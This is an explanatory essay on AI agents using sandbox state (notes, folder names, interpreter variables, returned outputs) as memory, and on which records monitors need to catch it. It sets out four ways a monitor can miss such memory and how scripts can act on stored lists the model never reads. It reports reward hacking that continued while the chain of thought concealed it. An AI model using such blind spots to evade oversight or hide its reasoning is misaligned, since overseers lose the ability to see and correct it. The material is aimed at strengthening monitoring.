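# Environment state as hidden memory for AI agents, and what monitors must cover

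## Agents, sandboxes and monitors

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as a command line or a web browser and reading their results. Its commands usually run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that keeps mistakes from affecting other systems. Developers watch agents with monitors, which are people, programs or other models that read some record of an agent's activity and look for unwanted behaviour. The model's context is the text and images it can read at a given step. Because a context has a maximum size, the software around the model clears or summarises it from time to time, but the files in the sandbox remain. An agent can therefore use those files to recover information that is no longer in its context, and a monitor that never looks at them may not notice.

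An agent might check a company's supplier invoices over two sessions. In the first, it gets through half the pile and finds that one supplier has billed twice for the same delivery. The second starts the next morning in the same sandbox, with an empty context. Several things in the sandbox could remind the agent of the day before. It may have left a notes file. It may have sorted the invoices into folders, so that the folder names and the order of the files show which invoices it has checked and which looked wrong. Or it may have saved a chart of spending by supplier, with one bar much taller than the rest, which it can reopen if its model can read images. The monitor in this example reads each session's tool calls and chain of thought (the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts or answers), but not the file tree.

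All of this is ordinary, tidy work, and the agent need not be hiding anything. But on the second morning it may skip a supplier's invoices for a reason the monitor can't find in that morning's record.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own machine. With the invoices filled in, it goes like this:

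1. The harness, the program that runs the loop, assembles the context: instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and the conversation so far.
2. The model reads the context and generates text. This may include some reasoning, and it leads either to a final answer or to a request for a tool call, such as listing the invoice folder.
3. The harness carries out the call.
4. The harness appends the result to the context and queries the model again.

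The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, so the model's next step depends on that request, not on anything the model kept from the last one. The tool calls change things outside the conversation. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written on the machine, which the closing message may only mention.

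A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the context window. The harness then compacts the context. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise the history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool outputs. The agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items. One of these is encrypted, so someone monitoring from the user's machine can see that it exists but cannot read it.

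A new session loses more than compaction does. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem* quotes the company as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The invoice agent's context no longer contains its messages, its reasoning, the tool results or the image of the chart. Whatever its commands changed outside the context is still there: files and their names, installed packages, caches, database rows, and the variables of a Python interpreter if it is still running. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's *accessed* state, which is what its context holds at a given model call, from its *accessible* state, which is the external memory it can reach only through tools.

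An agent can sometimes read or change state outside its sandbox. In Codex, the sandbox applies only to the built-in command-line tool, and tools from other servers must enforce their own limits. If the invoice agent can also write to the company's accounting system, a comment it leaves on a supplier's record will outlast the session, and no sandbox setting covers that record. In a real case from 2026, agents left notes in a shared package repository.

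### What a monitor can read

Monitors differ mostly in which records they get.

| Record | What it holds | What it shows about the invoice folders |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model's reasoning text | The plan to sort the invoices, if the model writes it out |
| Tool calls | Commands and their arguments | That the agent ran a sorting script, but perhaps not the names the script produced |
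| Tool results | Whatever each command returned | The folder names, if the agent lists them |
| Final outputs | The answer and the finished files | The list of invoices with problems |
| System logs | Processes, file operations and network connections, as the operating system or harness records them | Each move of a file, if logging covers that folder |

The records a monitor reads affect how much cheating it catches. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a language model monitored a coding agent during training, with access to the agent's chain of thought, intermediate actions and final outputs. A monitor that read the reasoning along with the actions caught far more cheating on the coding tests than one that read only the actions. But when OpenAI penalised the agent for reasoning that set off the monitor, the agent kept cheating, though less often, and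 its chain of thought stopped revealing the cheating. Both monitors worked from the running record of what the agent wrote and did, not from an inspection of the disk afterwards.

A running record may not fully replace such an inspection. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that separates the harness, the sandbox and the session, which is an append-only log. The log is durable, and the harness can use it to retrieve events that have dropped out of the context. But when the harness sends a command to the sandbox, it gets back only a string of text. If a script renames forty invoices and prints "done", the harness receives only that word, and the new names stay in the sandbox until someone looks them up.

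Anthropic's engineers had met a version of this problem in an earlier design, where everything ran in one container. They could observe it only through a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To find out more, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container, but the container often held users' data, which in effect ruled out debugging. The engineers were looking for faults rather than misbehaviour, but a safety monitor that inspects a customer's sandbox will run into the same privacy problem.

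On the second morning of the invoice example, the monitor sees a command that lists a folder but not the command's output. Giving it the tool results would solve much of this problem, but the names would look like any other directory listing, and the monitor would still have to work out that the previous day's session had chosen them.

### Why agents store information outside the model

Forbidding agents to leave anything behind would simplify monitoring, but it would also remove much of what makes long tasks possible. An Anthropic guide recommends that agents write notes to files and read them back after a context reset. In one example, Anthropic's model Claude kept tallies over thousands of game steps while playing Pokémon and drew maps without being told how to organise its memory. The guide also treats folder hierarchies, naming conventions and timestamps as useful signals for an agent.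 A file of test utilities, for instance, would seem to have a different purpose in a tests folder than among the core source code. The sorted invoices are therefore a plausible way to carry information.

External memory is also a standard product feature. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory of files that persist between conversations. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores and curates the memories. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, lists five agents that keep nothing between sessions and five command-line agents that keep some form of memory. Cline and Gemini CLI save rules they have learned, while OpenCode saves entire sessions, including tool outputs, in a database. Because of these differences, an auditor needs to know what kind of memory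 an agent has to know where to look.

There is good evidence that agents use what they save. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, trained small models on long shopping, programming and research tasks in which the harness replaced the context partway through but kept the workspace. When they blanked the saved files at the first replacement, average success fell by 14.1 percentage points. When they instead filled the files with content from a mismatched task, it fell by nearly as much, 11.5 points.

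The follow-up paper, *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), added website design among other tasks. In one run the agent wrote down what was wrong with a page it had built, lost its context, listed the files in its workspace, read the note and delivered the corrected page. The harness in these experiments normally requires a saved file before it replaces a context. When the researchers dropped that requirement, the trained agent's average success fell only slightly, from 64.6% to 62.6%, which suggests that the requirement alone did not explain the behaviour. The models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may depend on their files more or less than these did.

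### Persistent and reset interpreters

An agent can store information in files. It can also store it in a Python interpreter, because variables that one command creates may still be there for the next. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an agent expects those variables to survive and they don't.

In their main task, the agent inspects items with hidden attributes, builds a table of what it finds, and tries to pick the most valuable set under a weight limit. The interpreter either keeps the agent's variables between turns (persistent) or wipes them (reset). Progress in the task and anything the agent has printed into its context survive in both cases. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on examples from the persistent interpreter and another on examples from the reset one. Both sets of examples came from the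 same 1,000 task instances. They then tested each copy under both conditions on 25 new tasks, and also varied the number of tool calls allowed per turn. Scores are shares of the best possible value.

| Training interpreter | Test interpreter | Up to 25 calls per turn | Up to 80 calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Persistent | Reset | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Reset | Persistent | 0.12 | 0.23 |
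| Reset | Reset | 0.26 | 0.51 |

With a limit of 80 calls, the agent that had trained with persistent variables could usually rebuild its lost table within one turn. It kept most of its score but used 4.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). With a limit of 25 calls, the agent ran out of calls before it finished inspecting the items, the reset wiped the half-finished table, and the agent started over. It made 681 inspections per task on average but reached only about 26 different items.

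The size of the collapse is specific to this task and setup. The reset condition also came with different instructions, and the two copies had trained on examples of different lengths, so the table does not isolate the effect of persistence. In a further experiment, May and colleagues preserved the variables after an interrupted turn without telling the agent, and it recovered only 17% of the lost quality. The information was still in the interpreter, but the agent mostly failed to use it. Whether leftover state counts as memory will therefore have to depend on whether the agent uses it, not only on whether it survives.

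If the invoice agent's first session left an interpreter running, yesterday's table of suppliers may still be in a variable, and a complete listing of the file tree would not include it.

### Private memory and the Hangman problem

Some tasks need memory that one party cannot see. In Hangman, for example, the host chooses a word, hides it from the player and answers each guess truthfully. An ordinary chat system discards the model's reasoning after each turn, including the chosen word.

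Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, proved that an agent that sees only the public conversation cannot guarantee both secrecy and consistency. Suppose that "cable" and "table" both fit the conversation so far, and the player guesses C. The correct reply is yes if the secret word is "cable" and no if it is "table". But the agent draws its reply from a distribution π(· | H, x) that depends only on the public history H and the new guess x. Those are identical in the two cases, so the distribution is too, and it cannot guarantee the correct reply in both. The proof assumes that the agent could have chosen more than one word, since a model that always picked the same word would need no memory.

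The experiment ran a game for four turns and then split it into branches. In one branch, the player asked the model to reveal its secret word. In the others, the player asked about five candidate words that all fitted the game so far, including the revealed word. The model passed if it had not leaked the word earlier and confirmed only that word. Across 50 games for each combination of model and method, four open-weight models passed 2% to 12% of the time with no memory, and 0% to 14% with memory systems that retrieve facts from the past conversation. In the best private-memory design, the model rewrote a block of private text after every turn, and the harness put it back into the prompt. With this design, the models passed 76% to 100% of the time. In a second game, where the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness, pass rates varied more widely, from 18% to 96%.

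The private text typically took up fewer than 100 tokens, so even a very small memory can determine how an agent behaves. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that a private workspace also creates a safety risk, because it allows reasoning that neither the user nor the provider can easily examine unless somebody monitors it. Monitoring would be easy enough in their own design, since the private text passes through the prompt on every turn, where a monitor could read it even though the player cannot.

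The invoice agent has no such single place for a monitor to read. Information from its earlier work may reach it through the notes file, the folder names, the chart, a variable in a running interpreter or a comment in the accounting system, and each of these has a legitimate use. The monitor's designers must work out which of these stores it has to inspect and how to tell whether they have missed any.

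## When part of the environment counts as an agent's memory

Most of what survives the night in the invoice agent's sandbox has no bearing on what the agent does the next morning. A definition of external memory has to separate the folder names that lead it to skip a supplier from the thousands of system files beside them. Three steps get most of the way:

1. Write: something the agent does changes the environment.
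2. Persist: the change lasts until a later step.
3. Read: at that later step, the agent takes in some of the changed state.

The state must also affect what the agent does later. Suppose the second morning were rerun with everything the same, except that the folders looked as they would have if the first session had never sorted them. The folders served as external memory if this change would have altered the agent's actions, such as the order in which it worked through the suppliers, or the probability of those actions.

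This definition excludes anything the agent did not put in the environment or does not use. If an employee adds new invoices to a folder overnight and the agent reads and acts on them, they are ordinary input because the agent did not put them there. Variables left in a running interpreter count only if the agent uses them. Something can count as memory even if the agent did not mean to leave a record or the record is not in words.

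To tell whether part of the environment counts as an agent's memory, we have to compare runs, for instance with one in a sandbox that an auditor has reset. Inspecting the disk alone isn't enough.

### Observations that guarantee a past

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give a mathematical account of external memory for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. At each time step t the agent receives an observation Oₜ and takes an action. Its history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. An artifact is an observation o that guarantees that some different observation, o′, occurred earlier:

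P(o′ earlier | o now) = 1

One example is a reader called Alice, who folds the corner of a page to mark her place in a book and unfolds it when she resumes. She can see a folded page, an unfolded page or something unrelated. A folded page only ever appears after an unfolded one, so the fold guarantees that she saw the unfolded page before. The formal version captures only that guarantee. Alice wants to know which page she had reached, and she learns that from where the fold is in the book.

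The main result is the Artifact Reduction Theorem. Take a history H that contains m observations, at least one of them an artifact. Then there is a shorter history H′, with m − 1 observations, such that

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

Here I(X; Y) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. In words, the shorter history predicts the next observation exactly as well as the full one. The proof deletes the observation that the artifact guarantees, k steps back, and splits the information in the full history into two parts:

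I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′) + I(Oₜ₊₁; Oₜ₋ₖ | H′)

The last term is what the deleted observation adds once the rest is known. It is zero because the artifact is still in H′ and determines the deleted observation. With several artifacts, more observations can be deleted in the same way, as long as the artifacts point to different earlier observations.

The theorem measures the length of a history in observations, not bits. The deleted observation was redundant, so the shorter history holds as much information as the longer one. The agent saves the space it would have used to record something it can work out from its current surroundings.

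### Measuring external memory by what it replaces

The theorem does not show that any agent benefits, so Martin and colleagues compare agents of different capacity, measured by the number of learnable parameters. Their control environment, called an artifactless copy, has the same observations, actions, rewards and possible moves as the original, but enough added randomness that no observation guarantees that another came earlier. An agent externalises memory if every agent of the same design, with the same capacity or less, performs worse in the copy.

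*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* also tries to bound how much memory the agent has externalised by the difference in capacity between the agent in the copy and the agent in the original. But the definition only considers agents in the copy that are no larger than the original agent, so that difference is never positive. In a May talk with the same title, Martin (2026) offers a repaired definition with two conditions. Some larger agent in the copy must do no better than the original agent, and every agent in the copy of the same size or smaller must do worse. The bound is then the difference in capacity between the original agent and the larger one that it matches.

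The argument for this rests on two assumptions set out in the talk: a goal requires a fixed amount of capacity, and capacity can come only from the agent or the environment. If an agent reaches the same goal with less capacity of its own, the environment must have supplied the rest. The weak point is that an environment can make a task easier without storing anything about the agent's past, as a signpost does. Matched performance therefore shows that the environment helped, but not that it served as memory.

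### The navigation experiments

The agents in the experiments had to find a goal in a 13 by 13 grid. Each cell had its own pattern of black specks. The agent saw the 3 by 3 block of cells around it, but this view didn't show walls, the goal or the agent's position. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and returned the agent to the start. Every other move earned nothing.

Martin and colleagues tested linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels the agent sees, and a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates it with a neural network. They ran each combination with 30 random seeds (30 different sets of starting parameters) and compared agents that saw some kind of marking with agents that saw none. The table gives the linear agents' average total reward, which equals the average number of times they reached the goal.

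| Visible marking | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path 8 steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
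| Agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

An agent that could see the shortest path and had 16 weights per action collected more than three times as much reward as an agent that had 64 weights per action but could not see the path. By the capacity measure, the path replaced up to 48 weights per action. Martin and colleagues report that linear agents need at least 256 weights to reach the goal without a path. The totals suggest that they need this many to reach it reliably, since the 64-weight agent reached it about 1,900 times in an average run.

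The agents did more than follow the line. The misleading path heads towards the goal and then veers off, yet a 400-weight agent that saw it beat a 576-weight agent that saw no path. A 256-weight agent with a random path beat a 400-weight agent without one. A 256-weight agent also beat an unaided 400-weight one when the grid had landmarks, which were scattered shapes such as circles and triangles. Presumably any distinctive mark helps an agent tell one place from another. The landmark result is the weakest of these, because it is the only landmark pairing of these agents to pass the test, and the unaided agents happened to do worse with 400 weights than with 256. The DQN agents passed in some cases with the longer path, the random path and the landmarks, but never with the misleading path.

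The researchers reduced the linear agents' capacity by cropping the image, so a 16-weight agent saw only the 4 by 4 pixels around its position while a 576-weight agent saw all 24 by 24. The small agents therefore had a narrower view as well as less memory, and the path may have partly made up for both. The DQN agents all received the full image. For them, the shortest path raised the average total at all eight network sizes, but always by far less than the jump from 184 to 6,467.

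A more basic objection is that the experimenters drew the paths and landmarks. The agent only read them, so under the three-step definition they are signposts rather than memory. Martin and colleagues take the results to suggest that reading matters more than writing when an agent learns to navigate. It seems simpler to say that their measure detects useful signposts as well as memory.

Only the fading trail includes all three steps. As the agent moved, specks of path appeared between the cell it left and the cell it entered, and random deletions gradually removed them. The agent received no reward for laying, keeping or following the trail. It had no separate action for writing, because the trail was a by-product of movement. According to Martin, the trail settled along the places the agent visited most and approached the best route over time.

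The trail raised the average total at all five sizes, but the evidence that it replaced capacity is weak. Of the ten possible pairings of a smaller agent with a trail and a larger agent without one, the smaller agent scored higher in only one. That pairing was 256 weights against 400, and the unaided score dips again at 400. DQN could not learn a good policy in this setting, which the researchers attribute to its training on stored past experience while the trail keeps changing.

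Even so, the trail shows that external memory can arise without anyone asking for it. An auditor who finds no instruction or reward for keeping notes cannot conclude that an agent has no external memory. The grid agents are far simpler than language models, but a language model agent that sorts files as part of its job also leaves a trail as a by-product.

### Problems with the definition of an artifact

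If every episode starts with the same observation, as many agent sessions start with the same instructions, then every different observation is an artifact, because it guarantees that the opening one occurred earlier. This is true of the grid. Each episode begins in the same cell and each cell has its own pattern, so an agent with the full image that sees any other cell must have seen the starting cell earlier. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes every observation except the starting one an artifact, even in the grid with no path, which is supposed to be the artifactless control.

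The talk tightens the definition by tying each artifact to one particular earlier observation and adding a condition on the moments in between. Tying the artifact to one observation does not help here, because the opening observation is the same every time. It would be better to require that the artifact reduce the agent's uncertainty about the earlier observation. The agent can already be certain of how the episode began before it looks around, so the mutual information between the opening observation and the present one is zero. Alice's fold would still count as an artifact wherever she could not have been sure, before seeing the fold, that she had seen the unfolded page.

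Another problem is that the definition requires only that o′ happened at some earlier time, while the proof of the theorem assumes that it happened exactly k steps ago. In the invoice example, a folder named "checked" may guarantee that the agent has opened an invoice without showing whether it did so on Monday, Tuesday or both. If the shortened history drops Tuesday's reading, the folder cannot restore it, which could matter a great deal if the supplier sent a corrected version on Monday night. The theorem holds when the delay is fixed, or when something else, such as a reliable timestamp, supplies the time.

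Nearly all clues in a real sandbox are only probable. A colleague might have made the "checked" folder, for example. Suppose it is equally likely beforehand that a supplier did or did not bill twice, and that the folder name is wrong 1% of the time in either case. The name is then not an artifact, even though it supplies about 0.92 bits of information, compared with 1 bit from a perfectly reliable name. The definition of an artifactless copy has the same gap, because it allows the added randomness to be arbitrarily small. A copy in which every clue is right 99% of the time would qualify. Martin and colleagues accept that external memory need not involve certainty and leave partial information to future work. For an auditor, it is more useful to know how much information a trace carries about the past than whether it guarantees anything.

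### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address there and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory works normally, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it, because the information plays the same part in guiding what each of them does.

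They add a twin of Otto who is physically identical from the skin inwards but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street. Rerunning the invoice agent's second morning is a similar test, because it keeps the agent the same and changes what is outside it to see whether the behaviour changes.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing:

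- He rarely acts on such matters without consulting the notebook.
- The information is easy to get at.
- He accepts it automatically when he reads it.
- It is there because he consciously accepted it in the past.

They are unsure that belief requires the last of these. They would be much less willing to say that Otto had a standing belief about something he had looked up in a book just once.

An auditor should not use these criteria to test for external memory. An agent may still act on a file that it read only once, had trouble finding and half doubts. Clark and Chalmers ask when something outside a person is part of that person's mind, which a monitor does not need to settle.

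In *Is external memory memory?*, Michaelian (2012) objects that human memory itself lacks most of the four features. People store things they never believed, often cannot retrieve what they have stored, and assess what they recall before accepting it. Human memory has only constant access, and that feature alone would also count someone else's notebook as part of a person's memory. Michaelian tries looser criteria, which Otto's notebook also meets: access is constant, at least some information is available, the person decides whether to accept it, and storage depends on relevance.

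Michaelian still concludes that external memory is not memory. Human memory reconstructs the past, often with the same processes people use to imagine the future, while a notebook preserves its entries unchanged. He thinks the two do such different jobs that no single theory of memory could cover both. Martin and colleagues borrow criteria from his paper to support calling their paths external memory, which fits a little awkwardly with his conclusion.

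His conclusion need not worry an auditor, though, because he is asking whether notebooks and brains belong to the same natural kind, and he does not deny that a notebook can change what its owner does. He also says that external stores are good for exact copies, items kept just in case, and information that nobody will need for a long time, all of which are good reasons for an agent to write a file.

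### Slime trails

External memory does not require a mind anything like Otto's. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with no brain, and leaves a trail of slime wherever it crawls. Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012), in *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, gave it a choice of two paths to the same food, one clean and one with slime on it. It took the clean path in 39 of 40 trials. When both paths had slime, it showed no preference.

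They then put a U-shaped barrier between the slime mould and a source of glucose. On a clean surface, 96% of 24 slime moulds reached the glucose within 120 hours. When the researchers covered the surface with slime beforehand, so that a fresh trail no longer stood out, 33% of 24 did. Without the barrier, the coating made no detectable difference, so it does not seem to have stopped them from sensing the food. The coated dish serves as an artifactless copy and is rather better than the grid with no path, because the organism still lays its trail and the coating removes only the information in it.

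Sims and Kiverstein (2021), in *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind*, argue that this is a case of extended cognition, in which part of the thinking takes place outside the organism. Martin and colleagues draw on that paper for three requirements. A memory should be valuable for decisions and open to change, and some process should select what is relevant. The fading trail in the grid plausibly meets all three. The fixed paths fail the second because they do not change, and Martin and colleagues suggest that the requirements may need refining.

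The requirement that a memory be valuable also looks doubtful. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime-mould research, describes later experiments in which the trail helped in open and simple mazes but not in complex ones. In a maze with long dead ends, an organism that avoids its own slime cannot quickly go back the way it came. If external memory had to improve performance, the trail would not count as memory in the complex mazes, even though the organism responds to it in the same way. It still meets the three-step definition. A stale "checked" folder that leads the invoice agent to skip a corrected invoice is also memory, and a monitor has at least as much reason to look for harmful memory as for helpful memory.

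### Stigmergy

Ants leave scent trails that other ants follow to food, and Reid and colleagues describe the network of trails as the whole colony's external memory. Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, traces the broader term for this kind of process, stigmergy, to the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who proposed it in 1959 to explain how insects coordinate their work. In stigmergy, work leaves a trace in the environment, and the trace stimulates more work "by the same or other agents". Tasks can then happen in the right order without a plan, a controller or direct contact. Heylighen adds that the participants do not need to understand the overall picture, as long as they act locally, leave visible traces and respond adequately to the traces of others.

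Stigmergy partly overlaps with external memory. Its purpose is coordination, and the trace only has to prompt the next action. If the invoice agent sorts half the pile and this prompts it to continue the next day, the pile is both a stigmergic trace and external memory. If a second agent continues the sorting, it is still stigmergy, but it is less clear whose memory the pile is.

### Four hard cases

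If the invoice agent writes a notes file and never reads it again, the file is not external memory. Sims likewise says in *Memories without brains* that a slime trail is not a memory trace if no slime mould ever meets it again. Otto's case is different, because Clark and Chalmers credit him with a belief while his notebook is closed on the grounds that he consults it all the time. An auditor should still record the unread file, because the agent may open it next week. An agent can also learn a file's name, size and date by listing the directory, so it is hard to be sure that it has taken nothing from a file it never opened.

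A trace that the agent leaves by accident counts as memory if it later affects behaviour. If a script crashes and leaves a temporary file listing the first 200 invoices, the agent can use the file to find its place as easily as it could use a deliberate note. The grid agents could not choose whether to leave a trail, and Sims points out that slime moulds leave theirs everywhere without having learned anything. Only the requirement that Otto consciously accepted his notes would exclude such traces, and Clark and Chalmers were themselves unsure about that requirement. Whether the agent meant to leave the trace affects how an investigator should judge the agent, but not whether the trace is memory.

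A note written by another agent is harder to classify. Suppose a payments agent leaves a list of suppliers to avoid, and the invoice agent reads it. Sims would assign the memory to the reader, as he does when one slime mould uses a close relative's trail. Clark and Chalmers allow that one partner in a very interdependent couple might serve as the other's memory. Michaelian takes it as obvious that someone else's notebook is not part of one's own memory. Under the three-step definition, the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. The list is external memory if the two agents count as one system, but only a message if the invoice agent is considered alone, because that agent did not write it.

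Whether a file is memory or a message can also be unclear for a single agent working over two days. Monday's and Tuesday's sessions share a model and a job but no context, so calling them one agent is partly a convention. The convention is sensible when an operator runs them as a continuing worker, and files written on Monday then count as memory for Tuesday's session. A monitor needs much the same records whether a file is memory or a message, plus a record of who wrote it. The classification can also change while the agents are running, as it did in the 2026 package-repository case, where notes became a message board.

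The remaining case does not need a file in the sandbox. *Position* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) defines implicit memory as a model's ability to carry state between otherwise independent interactions by encoding information in its outputs and recovering it when those outputs come back as input. For example, a programmer might ask a model for code, then paste it into a new session days later and ask for changes. The model then receives its earlier output as input without any memory product.

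Salem and colleagues describe this kind of memory as append-only, because a model can add information to an output but cannot reliably delete any. If an item is missing from its input, the model cannot determine whether an earlier session removed it or someone pasted in an older version. They also distinguish induced implicit memory, which someone deliberately creates, from organic implicit memory, which would emerge without anyone intending it. They show that prompting or fine-tuning can induce implicit memory in current models, including for harmful purposes, but they do not claim that the organic form occurs yet.

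A model's output counts as external memory whenever it returns as input and changes what the model does. A person or another program keeps the output and brings it back, and it doesn't have to be secret. Suppose the invoice agent's manager pastes Monday's report into Tuesday's session, and the agent then skips every supplier the report lists as checked. The report is external memory, even though it is written in plain English. Overnight, its only copy may have been in the manager's inbox, which the sandbox's logs do not cover.

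## When that memory is hidden from a monitor

External memory is hidden from a monitor if the monitor does not see its content or its use, or sees them but cannot interpret them. Whether memory is hidden therefore depends on who is looking and what records they have. The manager can read Monday's report in the inbox, but a monitor that has only the sandbox's logs cannot. Folder names can be hidden from a program that reads tool calls but obvious to an employee who opens the folder.

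A monitor can see what the memory contains but not the agent's use of it, for example if it has a copy of Monday night's disk but no record of Tuesday's session. If it has Tuesday's commands but not their results, it can see that the agent used the memory but not what the memory contained.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. In practice the evidence is often narrower. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common for a language model to monitor an agent by reviewing its actions, its chain of thought, or both. If no command displays a file's contents, those contents appear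 in neither record.

### Four ways to miss the same folders

Suppose Monday's session sorted the invoices into two folders, A and B, and put the suppliers that looked wrong in B. On Tuesday the agent lists both folders and works only through A. A monitor could miss the reason in four ways:

1. Never recorded: the log keeps commands but not their results. The sorting script printed only "done", and Tuesday's listing is missing too, so only the folders themselves show which suppliers are in B.
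2. Recorded but not read: the operating system logs every file that moves, but the monitor reads only tool calls and chain of thought.
3. Read but not interpretable: the monitor reads Tuesday's listing and sees the suppliers under B, but no record explains what B means.
4. Interpretable only when several records are joined: Monday's chain of thought explains that B is for suppliers that look wrong, and Tuesday's listing shows which suppliers those are. A monitor that reviews each session alone never has both facts.

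Reading the logs more closely won't reveal folder names that nobody recorded, and more logging won't help a monitor that already has the listing but can't interpret it. An auditor can still find unrecorded names by opening the folders while the sandbox exists, but the names are lost once the operator deletes it.

Sometimes neither record is any use without the other. Suppose a given supplier is equally likely to be under suspicion or not, and Monday's session was equally likely to use A or B for the suspicious ones. Let K be whether the supplier is under suspicion, R₁ Monday's explanation of the letters, and R₂ Tuesday's listing. Then

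I(K; R₁) = 0

I(K; R₂) = 0

I(K; R₁, R₂) = 1 bit

Either record alone gives the monitor no information about the answer, but the two together settle the question. Real records rarely separate the information this completely. For instance, the folder of suspicious suppliers would probably be the smaller one, so folder size would give a monitor some evidence.

### Private, secret, encrypted and concealed

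Private memory, which only some parties have permission to read, can still be visible to a monitor. In the Hangman experiment, the player could not read the model's private text, but a monitor that read the prompts could have. A monitor can also miss memory that is not private, such as invoice folders that every employee has permission to open but the monitor never checks.

A password in a settings file is a secret because someone means to keep it from others, but it may appear in full in the monitor's records, and it is not the agent's memory if someone else put it there. Whether encryption hides something from a monitor depends on who holds the key. The encrypted item that Codex puts in a compacted conversation is hidden from a monitor on the user's machine, but not necessarily from one at OpenAI.

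An agent may try to hide memory from a monitor and fail, for example by putting a note in an obscure directory that the monitor scans anyway. Memory can also be hidden when nobody tried to hide it, as when a crashed script leaves behind a temporary file that the monitor doesn't check. It can even become hidden without any change in the agent's behavior. If a company shortens its logs to save storage, the monitor may no longer have access to folder names that the logs used to include.

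Hidden memory is therefore poor evidence of bad intent. To find out whether the agent meant to hide something, an investigator needs other evidence, such as reasoning that mentions the monitor or different behaviour when the agent believes nobody is watching.

### The argument that nothing can stay hidden

There is a good argument that a careful developer need not worry about any of this:

1. A model learns about its environment only through its inputs.
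2. It changes its environment only through its outputs.
3. A monitor can read both.
4. So no memory in the environment can escape the monitor.

The LessWrong post *stopping unaligned llms is easy* proposes that a simpler language model check every output of a larger AI system before it goes anywhere, and stop the whole system if an output fails. The post assumes that no single call to a model is superintelligent, that the models keep no state of their own, and that only plain text passes from one call to the next. A commenter objected that an AI could keep its state in the environment instead, and that this would be "nearly impossible to fully trace or mitigate". The reply was that tool use also goes through text, so the checker needs only the model's input and output.

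As a claim about the model, this is largely right. Let C be the exact context at some step, E the state of the environment, and A the model's next output. While its weights stay fixed, the model draws A from a distribution that depends only on C, so

I(A; E | C) = 0

Someone who already knows the model's context can't predict what it will write next any better by also looking at the environment. The folder names can affect the model's first move on Tuesday only if they are in Tuesday's context, and a monitor with an exact copy of that context has them too.

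The weights stay fixed only between training runs, though. The same commenter pointed out that the output of one AI influences the training data of the next. If a developer trains a new model on files from old sandboxes, information can reach that model without appearing in its context. The developer could still look for it in the training data.

### Programs that use stored state themselves

The formula above covers what the model writes. What happens in the sandbox also depends on what is already there:

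E′ = f(E, A)

Here E′ is the state of the environment after the output A has taken effect. Stored information can thus change what happens without passing through the context. Suppose Monday's script writes the names of the suspicious suppliers to a file and prints "done". On Tuesday the agent runs a payment script that loads the file, holds back those suppliers' payments and also prints "done". The list never appears in the text the model reads or writes, so a monitor that reads all of that text still misses it.

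The list is external memory if "the agent" includes the scripts it runs. If "the agent" means the model alone, one can fairly say the list is not its memory, because only the script read it. The company would presumably want its monitor to cover the list in either case.

The model wrote both scripts, so the monitor has read the code that makes the list and the code that uses it. The monitor could rerun Monday's script on the same invoices and get the same list. This works if the monitor has the invoices as they were on Monday and nothing else the script depends on has changed since, such as the date, a web page or the version of an installed package. It works less well for code the model did not write, such as a downloaded program that keeps its own cache.

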